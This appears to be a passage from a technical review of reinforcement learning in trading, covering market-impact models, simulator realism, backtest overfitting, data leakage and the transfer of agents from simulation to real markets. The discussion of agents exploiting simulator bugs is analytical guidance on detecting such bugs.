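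*Optimal Execution with Reinforcement Learning in a Multi-Agent Market Simulator* (Hafsi and Vittori, 2024) distinguishes kinds of market impact by how long they last. Temporary impact affects only the price of the trade itself and vanishes as new orders refill the order book. Permanent impact shifts the price for good, for example because other traders conclude that the buyer knew something they didn't. Transient impact fades gradually. Replaying recorded order books generally captures only temporary impact, because the recorded prices continue unchanged after the agent's trade.

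### Two formulas for market impact

A common formula, based on work by Almgren and Chriss, splits the cost of a trade into three parts. Abbade and Costa (2026), in *Realistic Market Impact Modeling for Reinforcement Learning Trading Environments*, write it as

cost = ½ασ(x/V) × xP + ε × xP + βσ(x/V) × xP

The agent trades x shares at price P. V is the average number of shares traded per day, σ is the daily volatility, and ε is half the spread as a fraction of the price. The terms are the costs of permanent impact, the spread and temporary impact, and α and β set the strength of the two kinds of impact. The ½ is there because the permanent price move builds up during the trade, so the agent pays half of it on average. Impact cost per dollar traded is proportional to order size, so doubling the order quadruples the total impact cost.

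Measurements of real orders support a different shape, the square-root law:

price move ≈ Yσ√(Q/V)

Traders usually split a large order, which researchers call a metaorder, into many small ones. Q is the size of the whole metaorder, and Y is a number close to 1.

The evidence for the law is strong. Sato and Kanazawa (2024), in *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?*, used eight years of records from every trading account on the Tokyo Stock Exchange. They fitted the exponent separately in 2,299 samples of individual stocks. It averaged 0.489 and varied between stocks by about as much as sampling error would produce. According to Bouchaud, Mastromatteo and Tóth (2026), in *On Bonart's interpretation of the Square-Root Impact Law*, the law holds across kinds of assets and periods, typically for orders of up to about a tenth of daily volume, although researchers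 still disagree about its cause. Y is less certain than the exponent. It averaged 0.84 in the Tokyo data, but *Empirical Confirmation of the Square-Root Law of Market Impact* (2026) estimates it at about 0.7 for Apple shares, or about 0.34 after a correction for the reconstruction of metaorders from anonymous data.

If a stock has a daily volatility of 2% and a daily volume of $1 billion, and Y is 1, a buy order for 1% of daily volume raises the price by 2% × √0.01, or 20 basis points. Because the price rises with the square root of the quantity bought, the average share costs two-thirds of this, about 13 basis points. If the impact has faded by the time the agent sells, the sale costs another 13. The table shows the results for an agent with a real edge of 10 basis points, before spread and fees.

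| Position | Share of daily volume | Price move per order | Profit in replay | Profit after impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 0.01% | 2 basis points | $100 | $73 |
| $625,000 | 0.0625% | 5 | $625 | $208 |
| $1 million | 0.1% | 6.3 | $1,000 | $157 |
| $10 million | 1% | 20 | $10,000 | −$16,667 |

In replay, profit grows without limit in proportion to the position. With impact, the best position is $625,000, and any position above $1.4 million loses money. Noble and colleagues saw the same contrast in their simulator. Without impact, the profit of a strategy with a predictive signal rose steadily with the maximum position they allowed, but with impact it flattened or fell beyond a certain size.

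The result depends heavily on Y. At the corrected Apple value of 0.34, the round trip on $10 million costs about 9 basis points instead of 27, and the trade makes a small profit before the spread.

A simulator can misapply the square-root law, which describes a whole metaorder and not each small order within it. Bouchaud and colleagues say that two metaorders of the same size have essentially the same impact whether they trade at 0.1% or 1% of market volume. Suppose a simulator applies the formula to every small order and makes each price move permanent. An agent buys 1% of daily volume in 100 equal orders. Each order raises the price by 2 basis points, so the price ends 200 basis points higher, and the agent has paid about 100 above the starting price on average. It then sells everything in one order, which lowers the price by only 20. The agent has earned about 80 basis points from a flaw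 in the simulator.

Permanent impact in the Almgren–Chriss formula does not have this flaw, because 100 small purchases move the price as much as one large sale of the same total size. But a linear formula is accurate only near the order size used to fit it. One that matches the square-root law at 1% of daily volume gives a price move of 0.2 basis points instead of 2 for an order of 0.01%, and 80 instead of 40 for an order of 4%.

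### When a small investor can ignore impact

An investor who buys $10,000 of the stock above can ignore market impact but not the spread. The order is 0.001% of the stock's daily volume, so the square-root law gives a price move of 0.6 basis points, or 63 cents on the order. If half the spread is five basis points, the default in Abbade and Costa's environments, the spread costs $5.

More generally, the price move is smaller than half the spread when the order is less than (ε/σ)² of daily volume. If ε is 0.05% and σ is 2%, the limit is 0.0625% of daily volume, which is $625,000 in a stock that trades $1 billion a day and $625 in one that trades $1 million a day, although less traded stocks usually have wider spreads.

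The square-root law is unreliable for very small orders. *Crossover from Linear to Square-Root Market Impact* (2018), a study of US institutional orders, finds that impact is proportional to size for small orders and to the square root of size only for larger ones. In *Co-impact* (2018), impact is also closer to linear for orders between 0.01% and 0.1% of volume, but below 0.01% it levels off at a small positive value. The paper's explanation is that investors often trade in the same direction at the same time, so the price move measured after a small order includes the impact of the other investors' orders.

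Market impact matters for a small investor who uses a popular policy. If 1,000 people each place the same $10,000 order on the same day, their combined $10 million of trades moves the price by about 20 basis points. Recorded prices include the effects of past crowds, but not the effect of many investors adopting a newly published policy.

### Agents trained with impact costs

Abbade and Costa added market impact to trading environments from *FinRL-Meta* and measured how it changes what agents learn. They trained standard deep reinforcement learning algorithms on daily prices of Nasdaq-100 stocks, once with a flat fee of 10 basis points and once with the linear Almgren–Chriss impact formula. Each trade's effect on price fades with a half-life of five days. Their library also offers the square-root law, but the experiments did not use it.

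The table shows some of the results on held-out prices. PPO and TD3 are two of the five algorithms, and "tuned" means an automatic search chose the settings. An equal-weighted Nasdaq-100 fund returned 19% over the same period.

| Task and algorithm | Return, flat fee | Return, impact costs | Daily turnover, flat fee | Daily turnover, impact costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock trading, PPO, tuned | 34% | 25% | 1.3% | 1.1% |
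| Stock trading, TD3, tuned | 24% | 30% | 4% | 3% |
| Stock trading, TD3, default settings | 22% | 18% | 19% | 1% |
| Portfolio weights, TD3, tuned | 26% | 32% | 1.5% | 1.8% |

The TD3 agent with default settings changed the most. Its trading costs fell from $200,000 to $8,000 a day and its turnover from 19% to 1%. Both fell by a factor of roughly 20, so the cost per dollar traded hardly changed. The agent probably traded less because the new formula makes each additional dollar in an order more expensive.

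The ranking of algorithms also changed. In the portfolio task, TD3 had the lowest return of the five with the flat fee and the highest with impact costs. In a third task, which allowed short selling and borrowing, one algorithm's Sharpe ratio rose from −2.1 to 0.3 while another's fell from −0.5 to −1.2. A developer who compares algorithms in an environment with flat fees may therefore choose one that does worse than the others under impact costs.

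The tuned agents' results need caution because the tuning seems to have used several months of the test period. Abbade and Costa say that they tuned the settings on data up to January 2025 and kept 2025 for the final test. But the tuned TD3 portfolio agent had a total return of 32% and an annualized return of about 19%, which implies a test of about 19 months. This matches the last tenth of their data, which would begin in mid-2024. Over 19 months, a Sharpe ratio also has a standard error of about 0.8, far more than the differences between the tuned agents' Sharpe ratios.

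Abbade and Costa also appear to have tested each agent with the same costs it trained with. Training an agent with the flat fee and then testing it with impact costs would have measured the gap most directly, by showing how much a developer loses by ignoring impact.

Longer training can make the problem worse. With default settings and impact costs, PPO's average order on the training data grew from 1% to 2.4% of daily volume as training continued. This is probably because the policy fitted the historical prices more closely, so large trades seemed worth their cost.

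### Robust training against one-sided impact

*Robust Reinforcement Learning in Finance* instead leaves impact out of the training prices. The agent trains by replay and prepares for impact through the worst-case objective described above. The new element is the shape of the set of possible markets.

An ordinary robust set is symmetric, so if it allows the price to rise by some amount after a purchase, it also allows an equal fall. But market impact pushes the price up when an agent buys and down when it sells. An agent that plans for the worst case in a symmetric set may avoid a purchase because the set allows buying to lower the price, which impact would not do.

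Let u be a list of changes to the probabilities of the possible next states, adding up to zero. The method allows every u that satisfies

‖u − u₁‖ + ‖u − u₂‖ ≤ β

This set has the same form as an ellipse, which is the set of points whose distances from two fixed points, the foci, add up to at most a given number. The developer chooses the foci u₁ and u₂ separately for each state and action, so the set can lean upward after a purchase and downward after a sale. With a single focus at zero, the set becomes the usual symmetric ball. In the experiments, only the price at which the agent trades can change.

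For some versions of this set, a formula gives the worst change u* directly, so training does not need a separate adversary. The agent learns the value of each state from the target

reward + δ × [value of the next recorded state + Σ u*(s′) × value of s′]

where δ is the discount factor and the sum runs over all possible next states. The sum is the only addition to ordinary training.

The researchers trained agents on minute-by-minute prices from May 2021 to May 2022 and tested them on data from June to December 2022. For the test, they reconstructed order books from trading data and filled each order level by level, as in the Amazon example. The table shows Sharpe ratios for two stocks and an S&P 500 fund. The momentum rule buys assets that have recently risen.

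| Asset | Momentum rule | Ordinary agent | Robust agent, symmetric set | Robust agent, elliptic set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | −0.95 | 1.74 | −0.28 | 2.48 |
| Microsoft | 1.10 | −1.75 | −0.82 | 1.20 |
| S&P 500 fund | 1.69 | −1.64 | 0.17 | 1.60 |

The elliptic agent beat the other two agents on all three assets. The paper reports that it always had the highest Sharpe ratio, but the momentum rule had a slightly higher one on the S&P 500 fund. With six months of data, each ratio has a standard error of about 1.4. The market also changed between training and testing, so market impact may not explain all of the ordinary agent's losses.

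A second test isolates impact better. Agents managed portfolios of five large funds, and the researchers compared the final value with and without impact as they increased the starting cash to about $200 million. The difference grew sharply for the ordinary agent and stayed small for the elliptic one. However, any agent that trades little would also show a small difference, even if it had learned nothing about impact. Both tests fill orders level by level, which captures only temporary impact, so neither covers the lasting price moves that large trades cause.

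### Markets made of simulated traders

An interactive simulator filled with artificial traders can produce lasting impact without a formula. The traders in ABIDES, a widely used simulator of this kind, follow simple rules. Hafsi and Vittori used a standard setup with 1,000 noise traders, 102 value traders, 12 momentum traders and market makers. Noise traders place random orders. Value traders buy when the price is below their estimate of the stock's worth and sell when it is above. Momentum traders follow recent price trends, and market makers continually offer to buy and sell.

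In this simulated market, a large purchase uses up the cheapest offers, the market makers raise their quotes, and value traders begin to sell. Hafsi and Vittori trained an agent to buy a block of shares over 30 minutes with one decision per second. It beat standard schedules, including one that spreads the purchase evenly over time, but they tested it only in the simulator.

The rules of the other traders determine how impact behaves. In this setup, the stock's underlying value follows a random process that the agent's trades do not affect, so value traders tend to push the price back after a large purchase, whether or not real traders would. In *Order Splitting and Liquidity Replenishment Are Jointly Necessary for the Square-Root Law* (2026), a market with four types of traders produces an exponent of 0.539, close to the square-root law's 0.5, but only when some traders split large orders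 and others keep replacing the offers that get used up.

Matching general market statistics does not show that a simulated market's rules are right. Dicks and Gebbie (2022), in *A simple learning agent interacting with an agent-based market model*, fitted a rule-based market to real data and added an agent that learns to split a large order. The price-impact curve kept its shape. But they acknowledge that different settings of such a market can reproduce the same statistics equally well, and those settings could respond differently to a new trader.

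### A simulator built from imitated traders

Zhang and Yu, in *An Interactive Simulation Framework by Ensemble Imitation Learning Agents*, a paper from the 2026 AAAI conference, replace hand-written rules with traders learned from data. They used minute-by-minute prices of a Nasdaq-100 fund from 2019 to 2024 and built the simulator in three steps:

1. They cut the history at major highs and lows, so that each piece covers a rising, falling or sideways market. On each piece, they labelled every minute "buy", "sell" or "hold" according to whether the price later rose or fell by a large amount. They then trained a neural network to imitate the labels, which produced ten artificial traders.
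2. They trained another network to turn the ten traders' actions into a price change that matches the recorded one.
3. They added a reinforcement learning agent, whose orders join those of the ten traders in setting the next price. The agent pays a fee of 0.5%.

They then tested the agent on 12 other stretches of recorded prices. The agent's volatility was 62% of the fund's, so the last column of the table below shows the estimated results of keeping 62% of the money in the fund and the rest in cash.

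| | Agent | Buy and hold | 62% in the fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average return, all 12 periods | 1.98% | 0.96% | 0.6% |
| Rising markets | 12.24% | 18.64% | 11.6% |
| Falling markets | −6.63% | −14.19% | −8.8% |
| Sideways markets | 0.32% | −1.56% | −1.0% |
| Average maximum drawdown | 4.97% | 9.11% | 5.6% |

Most of the reduction in drawdown comes from holding less of the fund. The agent still did somewhat better than the 62% position in every kind of market, which may reflect some skill in timing, but its average Sharpe ratio of 0.00077 per minute, or about 0.24 annualized, is too close to zero to establish this. A baseline that only imitates the labels had a higher Sharpe ratio, 0.00438 per minute, although it lost 0.64% on average. An agent trained on historical data without the simulator behaved almost exactly like buy and hold.

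The simulated impact is doubtful. The price network learned that prices rise when the ten traders want to buy. But the traders' training labels came from future prices, so they may want to buy because they recognize the start of a rise. The network could then have learned how well the traders forecast instead of how far their buying pushes the price. The reward also values the agent's shares at the simulated price, so if buying raises that price, the agent can earn reward by buying more of a stock it already owns.

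Tests on recorded prices cannot reveal either fault, because those prices do not react to the agent. Zhang and Yu acknowledge that the simulator has no order book and covers only one asset, and they plan several months of paper trading.

### Calibrating and checking simulated impact

A simple way to calibrate impact is to fit it to market data. *Agent-based Liquidity Risk Modelling for Financial Markets* (2025) estimates the impact of a trade by regressing price changes on net buying, second by second, over one day of trading in Hang Seng index futures. But good news makes people buy and also raises the price directly, so the regression can attribute the effect of the news to the buying.

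Noble and colleagues fitted their simulator to a target price-impact curve for a metaorder. Each trade adds to a running total of recent net buying, and its contribution fades over minutes. When the total is positive, sales become more likely, which slows the rise in price and pulls the price back after the metaorder ends. To find the strength of this effect that best matched the target, they simulated 100,000 purchases at each candidate strength. In the target, the price rises with the square root of time during the purchase. The price increase then falls to 41% of its peak after one more period of the same length and to 21% after four further periods. The curve is scaled to a peak of 1, so it describes the shape of the impact but not its size in basis points.

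Checks of a finished simulator vary in strictness. *TradeFM* (2026) tests whether added purchases raise the price and added sales lower it in a model that generates streams of trades, but a model whose impact was ten times too large would also pass. *Deep Learning Meets Queue-Reactive* (2025) goes further and fits an exponent of 0.55 to the simulator's response to larger orders. Neither check separates the impact of the shares an order uses up from the impact of other traders' reactions, a distinction made in *Reinforcement Learning in Queue-Reactive Models* (2025).

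Nigmatulin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LOB-Impact Benchmark*, designed a test that does separate them. It has four main steps:

1. Insert a metaorder of 100 small orders, making up 10% of trading while it runs, into the simulated market. Repeat with sales, and take half the difference between the two price moves, which cancels any drift in the simulator.
2. Run the same purchase again with the same random numbers, but hide it from the model that generates the other traders' orders. Any extra price move in the first run comes from their reactions.
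3. Fit the exponent and size of the impact and compare them with measurements from real markets.
4. Insert a shorter metaorder, stop, and see whether the price falls back. In real markets, impact drops to about two-thirds of its peak within one or two times the length of the metaorder, and to about half after ten times its length.

They applied the test to five neural networks that generate order-book messages, using five Nasdaq stocks. All five networks produced impact, and at least two-thirds of it came from the reactions of the simulated traders. But the exponents ranged from 0.63 to 1.21 instead of 0.5. For AMD shares, the impact was 4 to 17 times as large as in real markets. The exaggeration was greatest for Electronic Arts, the only stock the networks had not been trained on. None of the networks showed a convincing decline in impact after the metaorder ended. An agent trained in such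 a market would probably learn to trade too little and gain nothing by waiting for the price to recover.

A replay of recorded messages showed no market impact, even though the data were real. The neural networks that generated the most realistic messages sometimes had the least realistic impact, so developers have to test the two separately.

Nigmatulin and colleagues tested only metaorders that made up 10% of trading, using one size of small order for each stock and one month of data. A simulator that passed this test would still match only the average of other people's orders. Noble and colleagues recommend that traders with records of their own real orders fit the simulator to those instead.

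## Overfitting to historical tests

Even if a developer fixes every fault described so far, a policy can fail in the real market because it was chosen for a historical test result that was due to luck. This is called backtest overfitting. A better simulator could not have preserved the skill implied by the test score, because the policy never had it. In the breakdown of the gap into stages, the drop in performance appears mainly between the historical test and paper trading.

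### The best of many trials

Researchers use the same price history many times. A team that tries five algorithms, four sets of inputs and five random seeds gets 100 results for the same test period. If it publishes the best one, it has used the test period to choose the policy, so the test score is no longer unbiased.

Suppose that none of the 100 strategies has any skill, so each has a true Sharpe ratio of zero. Over two years, each measured ratio has a standard error of 1/√2, or about 0.71. Bailey, Borwein, López de Prado and Zhu (2014) used the following approximation for the highest of N independent results:

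expected best ≈ SE × [(1 − γ)Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γΦ⁻¹(1 − 1/(eN))]

Here γ is Euler's constant, about 0.577, e is about 2.718, and Φ⁻¹(q) is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability q. For 100 strategies, the bracket is 0.423 × 2.33 + 0.577 × 2.68, or about 2.53. The best of the 100 therefore has an expected Sharpe ratio of about 1.8, even though its true ratio is zero.

| Number of skill-free strategies | Best after 2 years | Best after 4 years | Best after 10 years |
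|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 1.6 | 1.0 |

With 100 trials, the test must cover more than six years before the expected best ratio falls below 1.

These figures assume independent strategies, but agents trained on the same assets tend to hold similar portfolios. If the correlation between their returns is 0.9, the expected best of 100 over two years falls from 1.8 to about 0.6, which is still larger than many reported improvements.

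Selection also exaggerates real skill. If the true Sharpe ratios of the 100 strategies vary around zero with a standard deviation of 0.3, the best ratio measured over two years will be about 1.9, but that strategy's true ratio will be only about 0.3. A developer who sees the ratio drop from 1.9 to 0.3 in paper trading may look for a fault in the simulator, even though most of the drop comes from selection.

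Readers can correct for this only if they know how many versions the researchers tried. Even an accurate count leaves out other teams' trials. Many studies use the same US stocks over the same years, so a new team often begins with designs that have already done well on its test period.

### The probability of backtest overfitting

Gort, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Cryptocurrency Trading*, tried to detect overfitted agents before the final test. The usual walk-forward method trains an agent on one period and chooses its settings on the next, so the choice depends on a single market situation. They instead used combinatorial cross-validation, which uses many combinations of training and validation periods, and combined it with an estimate of the probability of backtest overfitting that Bailey and colleagues had proposed for investment strategies in general.

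The data were five-minute prices of ten cryptocurrencies. The training period ran from February 2 to April 30, 2022, and the procedure has six steps:

1. Cut the training period into five equal blocks. Use two for validation and three for training, which gives ten possible splits.
2. Draw 50 combinations of settings, such as the learning rate and the size of the network, from a grid of 2,700. For each combination, train an agent on every split and record its returns on the validation blocks.
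3. Average the ten validation series for each combination into one series. Put the 50 series side by side as the columns of a table.
4. Cut the rows of the table into 14 groups. Call seven of them in-sample and the other seven out-of-sample, which can be done in 3,432 ways.
5. For each of these ways, find the combination with the best in-sample result and its out-of-sample rank r, from 1 for the worst to 50 for the best. Compute ω = r/51 and λ = ln(ω/(1 − ω)).
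6. The probability of overfitting, p, is the share of cases in which λ is negative, meaning that the in-sample winner ranked below the median out of sample.

For example, a winner that ranks 40th has ω = 0.78 and λ = 1.29, while one that ranks 10th has ω = 0.20 and λ = −1.41. If the 50 combinations differ only by luck, the winner's later rank is random and p is about 50%. If the same combination wins everywhere, p is close to zero.

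Gort and colleagues reject an agent if p is 10% or more. They call 10% a significance level, but it is only a cutoff for p and doesn't control how often the rule rejects a good agent.

They then tested five agents from May 1 to June 27, 2022, charging 0.3% per trade. Three used PPO with different validation methods, one used TD3, and one used SAC.

| Strategy | p | Decision | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
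| PPO, K-fold validation | 7.9% | accept | −55.5% |
| PPO, combinatorial validation | 8.0% | accept | −35.0% |
| TD3 | 9.6% | accept | −59.1% |
| PPO, walk-forward validation | 17.5% | reject | −49.4% |
| SAC | 21.3% | reject | −59.5% |
| Equal weights | – | – | −47.8% |
| Cryptocurrency index | – | – | −50.8% |

Every agent lost money in a market that crashed twice. Gort and colleagues conclude that less overfitted agents earned more, but only one of the three accepted agents did clearly better than the rejected ones. The agent with the lowest p lost more than the rejected walk-forward agent, and an equal-weight portfolio beat four of the five agents. The 58-day test leaves a standard error of about 2.5 on an annualized Sharpe ratio, so even a perfect ranking could not have confirmed the method.

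The test also had look-ahead bias. All agents sold everything when an index of cryptocurrency volatility passed 90.1. Gort and colleagues set this threshold to the average of the index during the two crashes, which fall inside the test period, so a trader at the end of April could not have known it.

Averaging the ten validation series to estimate p mixes returns from different dates, because the splits cover different blocks. In nine of the ten splits, the agent trains on data from after part of its validation period. The main limitation is that p only measures how consistently one combination of settings beats the other 49 within three months of data. It can be low even when all 50 lose money, and it doesn't show how the settings would perform in a market unlike those three months.

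### Flaws that an agent learns to exploit

Overfitting to noise usually shows up when the agent is tested on new prices, but a bug in the simulator can go undetected in every historical test. The agent is trained to maximize reward and cannot distinguish a real profit opportunity from a bug.

The careless replay mentioned earlier, which fills orders at the price the agent has just observed, contains such a mistake. Suppose a share's value stays at $100, with a best bid of $99.95 and a best ask of $100.05. The recorded price is that of the last trade, so it jumps between the bid and the ask at random. The agent learns to buy at $99.95 and sell at $100.05. It completes one round trip every four periods on average, earning $1.95 per share over a day of 78 five-minute periods. In the real market it would buy at the ask and sell at the bid, and would lose the same amount.

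A held-out historical test would show the same false profit because it runs the same code. The estimated probability of overfitting would probably also be low, since the settings that best exploit the flaw would perform best in most periods. Filling each order at the next recorded price removes the false profit, and charging half the spread on each trade then reveals the loss. Developers can also look for such flaws by training the agent on artificial prices designed to be unpredictable. If the agent still earns a consistent profit, the simulator contains an error.

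A related mistake is to credit a day's return to a position that the agent chose after seeing that day's closing price. The agent can then always trade in the direction of the day's move. If it does so with a constant position size and daily returns are normal, its average profit is 0.80 times the daily volatility and the standard deviation of its profits is 0.60 times that volatility. Its daily Sharpe ratio is 1.32, or about 21 annualized.

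Pippas and colleagues found published Sharpe ratios of 21.2 in one paper and 217.68 in another, although in practice a ratio above 3 is exceptional. They suggest these high ratios may arise because researchers often let agents observe a price and trade at the same moment, and they recommend adding a delay. An agent that trades many times a day can in principle exceed 21, so a ratio of 21.2 alone is not proof of an error.

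### Leakage from the test period

Leakage occurs when information from the test period reaches the agent or the people who design it. A familiar form is survivorship bias, in which researchers test on companies they know survived or did well. If one company in ten fails completely over five years, leaving out the failures adds about two percentage points a year to the return of an equally weighted buy-and-hold portfolio. Pippas and colleagues criticize studies that test on successful companies such as Apple, and recommend using the companies that belonged to an index at each date.

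In his University of Turku master's thesis, *AI-Driven Portfolio Management*, Aarnio (2025) trained agents on ten large US stocks with complete records from 2010 to 2024, including Nvidia, which returned 65% a year in his data. He acknowledges the survivorship bias but argues that it cancels when he compares the agents with an equal-weight portfolio, because both hold the same ten stocks. It cancels only partly, and it probably favors the agents. An agent that puts most of its money into two or three stocks would normally risk a collapse in one of them, and choosing the list in hindsight removes that risk. An equal-weight portfolio benefits less because a collapse in one stock would do it less damage.

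Normalization can leak information less visibly. Neural networks train better when their inputs have similar scales, so developers usually subtract each input's average and divide by its standard deviation. If they calculate both from the whole data set, the agent learns how each price compares with later ones. For example, if a stock rises steadily from $100 to $200, its average is $150 and its standard deviation is about $29, so the first price becomes −1.7. A policy that buys at negative values and sells at positive ones looks skilled, but it relies on an average that nobody could have known when the stock was at $100.

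*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Portfolio Allocation* (Sood, Papasotiriou and colleagues, 2026) avoids leakage by scaling inputs using only data available up to each day. Aarnio scales inputs by the average and standard deviation of the training years throughout, which also avoids leakage but can put later inputs far outside the range seen in training. In his data, the three-month Treasury bill rate was near zero for most of the training period and rose above 5% during the test.

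### Language models that remember the test period

A language model can leak future information into a backtest even when the developer keeps all the data in time order. Its training text includes articles written after the simulated date, so its outputs may reflect the March 2020 stock crash and the recovery within months. The same leak affects a reinforcement learning agent if a language model supplies some of its inputs, as with the news ratings in *FinRL-DeepSeek*.

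Sury's commentary *Keeping Humans in the Loop* describes *Profit Mirage*, a paper that tested trading agents built on language models. The agents sometimes returned thousands of percent in historical tests. On data from after the models' training, the best agents lost at least half of their performance, and many had returns statistically indistinguishable from zero.

JPMorgan's July 2026 historical simulation shows how hard it is to rule out overfitting. The bank's strategists built eight agents that sort markets into four regimes, such as stagflation (weak growth with high inflation), and move money between stocks and bonds accordingly. The agents ran on language models from OpenAI and Anthropic (EMARKETER, *JPMorgan's AI agents outperformed traditional investment portfolios in a simulation*). All eight beat both a portfolio of 60% stocks and 40% bonds and the bank's own rules-based model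 (PYMNTS, *JPMorgan AI Agents Beat Traditional Investment Portfolios in Historical Simulations*, 2026). The best agent earned 0.7 percentage points a year more than the 60/40 portfolio over two decades, with lower volatility (李, *AI基金经理更厉害*, on a Chinese financial news site).

An agent could produce this result by memorizing one event. In 2008, US stocks lost 37% including dividends, and investment-grade bonds gained about 5%. An agent that copied the 60/40 portfolio but held only 30% in stocks that year would have earned about 0.7 percentage points a year more than the portfolio over twenty years, with lower volatility.

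Luck could also explain the best agent's margin. If its yearly return typically differed from that of the 60/40 portfolio by 4 percentage points, the average difference over 20 years would have a standard error of 0.9 points. The best of eight independent agents without skill would then win by 1.3 points on average. Luck is a weaker explanation for all eight agents winning, since eight independent agents without skill would all win only once in 256 tries. But agents that run on similar models share much of their knowledge of market history, so their results are not independent.

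The strategists warned against overconfident conclusions from in-sample results and did not present the simulation as proof that AI can consistently beat the market. *JPMorgan's AI beat the 60-40 in tests; advisors aren't worried* (Shaw, 2026) reports that they could not rule out that the agents had in effect cheated.

The safest remedy is to record the model's decisions before the outcomes exist. Chen and Pu (2026), in *Autonomous Market Intelligence*, have had a language model with live web search rate every stock in the Russell 1000 index each day since April 2025. The model's training data cannot contain outcomes that have not happened yet. However, a year of evidence takes a year to collect, and researchers cannot rerun the experiment on the same days with a better design.

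### Comparisons with mean-variance and equal-weight portfolios

Pippas and colleagues found that reinforcement learning agents generally beat their benchmarks, with a few exceptions among 167 publications. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a team that tries several variants can find a winning one by chance. If a team tries seven independent variants without skill, each with a 50% chance of beating the benchmark, there is a 99% chance that at least one does.

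The choice of benchmark matters too. Pippas and colleagues criticize a comparison in which the agent received more information than the classical method. They also found only one recent study that checked whether an agent's profits remained after accounting for well-known investment factors. Without that check, an agent can seem skilled when it merely holds the kinds of stocks that have earned high returns in the past.

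In work first presented at a 2023 workshop, Sood and colleagues, most of them at J.P. Morgan AI Research, designed a fairer comparison between a deep reinforcement learning agent and mean-variance optimization, the method behind the Markowitz portfolio described earlier. Both methods divided money among the S&P 500 sector indices and cash, used the last 60 days of returns, and aimed for a high Sharpe ratio. The agent also used three measures of market volatility.

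The researchers trained agents on five years of data, used the sixth for validation and the seventh for testing, then moved the window forward a year. This gave ten test years, from 2012 to 2021. For each window, they trained five agents with different random seeds and averaged their test results, which avoids reporting only the luckiest seed's result. They assumed no trading costs.

| | Reinforcement learning | Mean-variance |
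|---|---|---|
| Average annual return | 12.1% | 6.5% |
| Annual volatility | 12.5% | 14.6% |
| Sharpe ratio | 1.17 | 0.68 |
| Maximum drawdown | 33.0% | 33.0% |

The difference of 0.49 in Sharpe ratios is probably not due to chance. If the daily returns of the two portfolios have a correlation of 0.8, the standard error of the difference over ten years is about 0.2. The agent also changed its portfolio less, so including trading costs would probably have widened its lead.

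But this mean-variance portfolio was a weak baseline. It estimated each sector's expected return from only 60 days of prices, which gives a standard error of about 33 percentage points a year at 16% annual volatility. The optimizer therefore moved money towards sectors whose recent returns were high by luck. The study doesn't compare the agent with an equal-weight portfolio. The S&P 500 rose by about 14% a year over the ten test years, before dividends, so the agent earned less than the market, although with lower volatility.

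The choice of training settings may also have leaked information from the test years into training. Sood and colleagues used the same settings in all ten windows and chose them partly by a search on validation data. Each of nine of the ten validation years was also the test year of the previous window, so a search that covered all ten would have used most of the test period.

Aarnio chose a tougher benchmark, an equally weighted portfolio. Equal weights cannot be overfitted because they require no estimates, and a 2009 study by DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal found that more complex methods often fail to beat them. Aarnio trained three standard algorithms on daily data from 2010 to 2019, with a cost of 0.1% on each trade, and tested them on data from 2020 to 2024.

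| | Equal weights | DDPG | A2C | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual return | 20.9% | 19.6% | 17.6% | 17.1% |
| Sharpe ratio | 1.08 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Maximum drawdown | 30.7% | 32.5% | 33.4% | 31.9% |
| Trading costs, share of starting capital | 2% | 55% | 32% | 71% |
| p-value of the difference in Sharpe ratio | – | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.50 |

The equal-weight portfolio did better than the agents on every measure. Trading costs explain part of the difference, because the agents often moved large parts of the portfolio at once. Aarnio repeated the experiment with shorter training and several random seeds, though he doesn't state how many, and the median agent again had no advantage.

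The p-values imply a standard error of roughly 0.2 to 0.4 for each difference in Sharpe ratio, so a difference had to reach about 0.4 to 0.8 to be significant. These figures suggest that the test could easily have missed a moderate difference, although Aarnio believes it would probably have detected one. The p-values do not show that the agents were worse than equal weights, or that the two were equally good.

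Both studies appeared after the work of Gort and colleagues, but neither estimates the probability of backtest overfitting. Sood and colleagues instead average over seeds and test years, and Aarnio uses a bootstrap test, which resamples blocks of daily returns to estimate how large a difference chance alone would produce. A bootstrap test of one chosen agent doesn't correct for the number of versions the researcher tried before choosing it. This hardly matters for Aarnio's result, because such selection makes the agents look better, and they still lost.

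## Experiments that train in simulation and test on real prices

Sood et al. and Aarnio trained their agents on recorded prices, so their results don't show how well an artificial market prepares an agent for a real one. A cleaner test is to train the agent on simulated prices and then run the unchanged policy on recorded prices. The difference between its scores on simulated and recorded prices is the simulator-to-history part of the sim-to-real gap.

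Most experiments of this kind concern option hedging, which should be one of the easier financial tasks to transfer.

### Why hedging should transfer more easily than portfolio selection

A call option pays its owner the amount by which an index ends above a fixed price, called the strike. The seller loses money when the index rises, and can offset the loss by owning some of the index. Delta is the change in the option's price when the index rises by one dollar, and a seller who owns delta units of the index breaks even on small moves. Vega is the change in the option's price when implied volatility rises by one percentage point. The index has no vega, so a seller who also wants protection against volatility has to buy another option.

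If the seller owns h units of the index and no other option, the result over a short period is approximately

result ≈ (h − delta) × index move − vega × change in implied volatility

plus smaller terms that do not depend on the direction of the index. When h equals delta, the first term is zero whether the index rises or falls, so the seller does not need to forecast the market. The Black–Scholes formula for delta does not contain the index's average return at all. A simulator can therefore have the wrong drift and still teach a good hedge. In portfolio selection, the best position is proportional to the drift.

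Suppose an index stands at $100 with a volatility of 16%, and a trader has sold a three-month call with a strike of $105. The call's delta is 0.28, so the correct hedge is 0.28 units of the index. An agent trained in a simulator with a volatility of 20% would hold about 0.33 units. The extra 0.05 units are about a sixth of the correct hedge. Because variance grows with the square of the exposure, the agent's hedge still removes about 97% of the variance that comes from the index. A drift error of 4 percentage points a year would change the result on the extra units by about 5 cents over the three months. In the earlier fund example, the same drift error doubled the position and eliminated the benefit of investing.

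In both tasks, the penalty for a wrong position grows with the square of the error, but the errors are likely to be much smaller in hedging because volatility is far easier to estimate than drift. A hedging agent can also get the market's current estimate of volatility from option prices every day, while no comparable price exists for drift.

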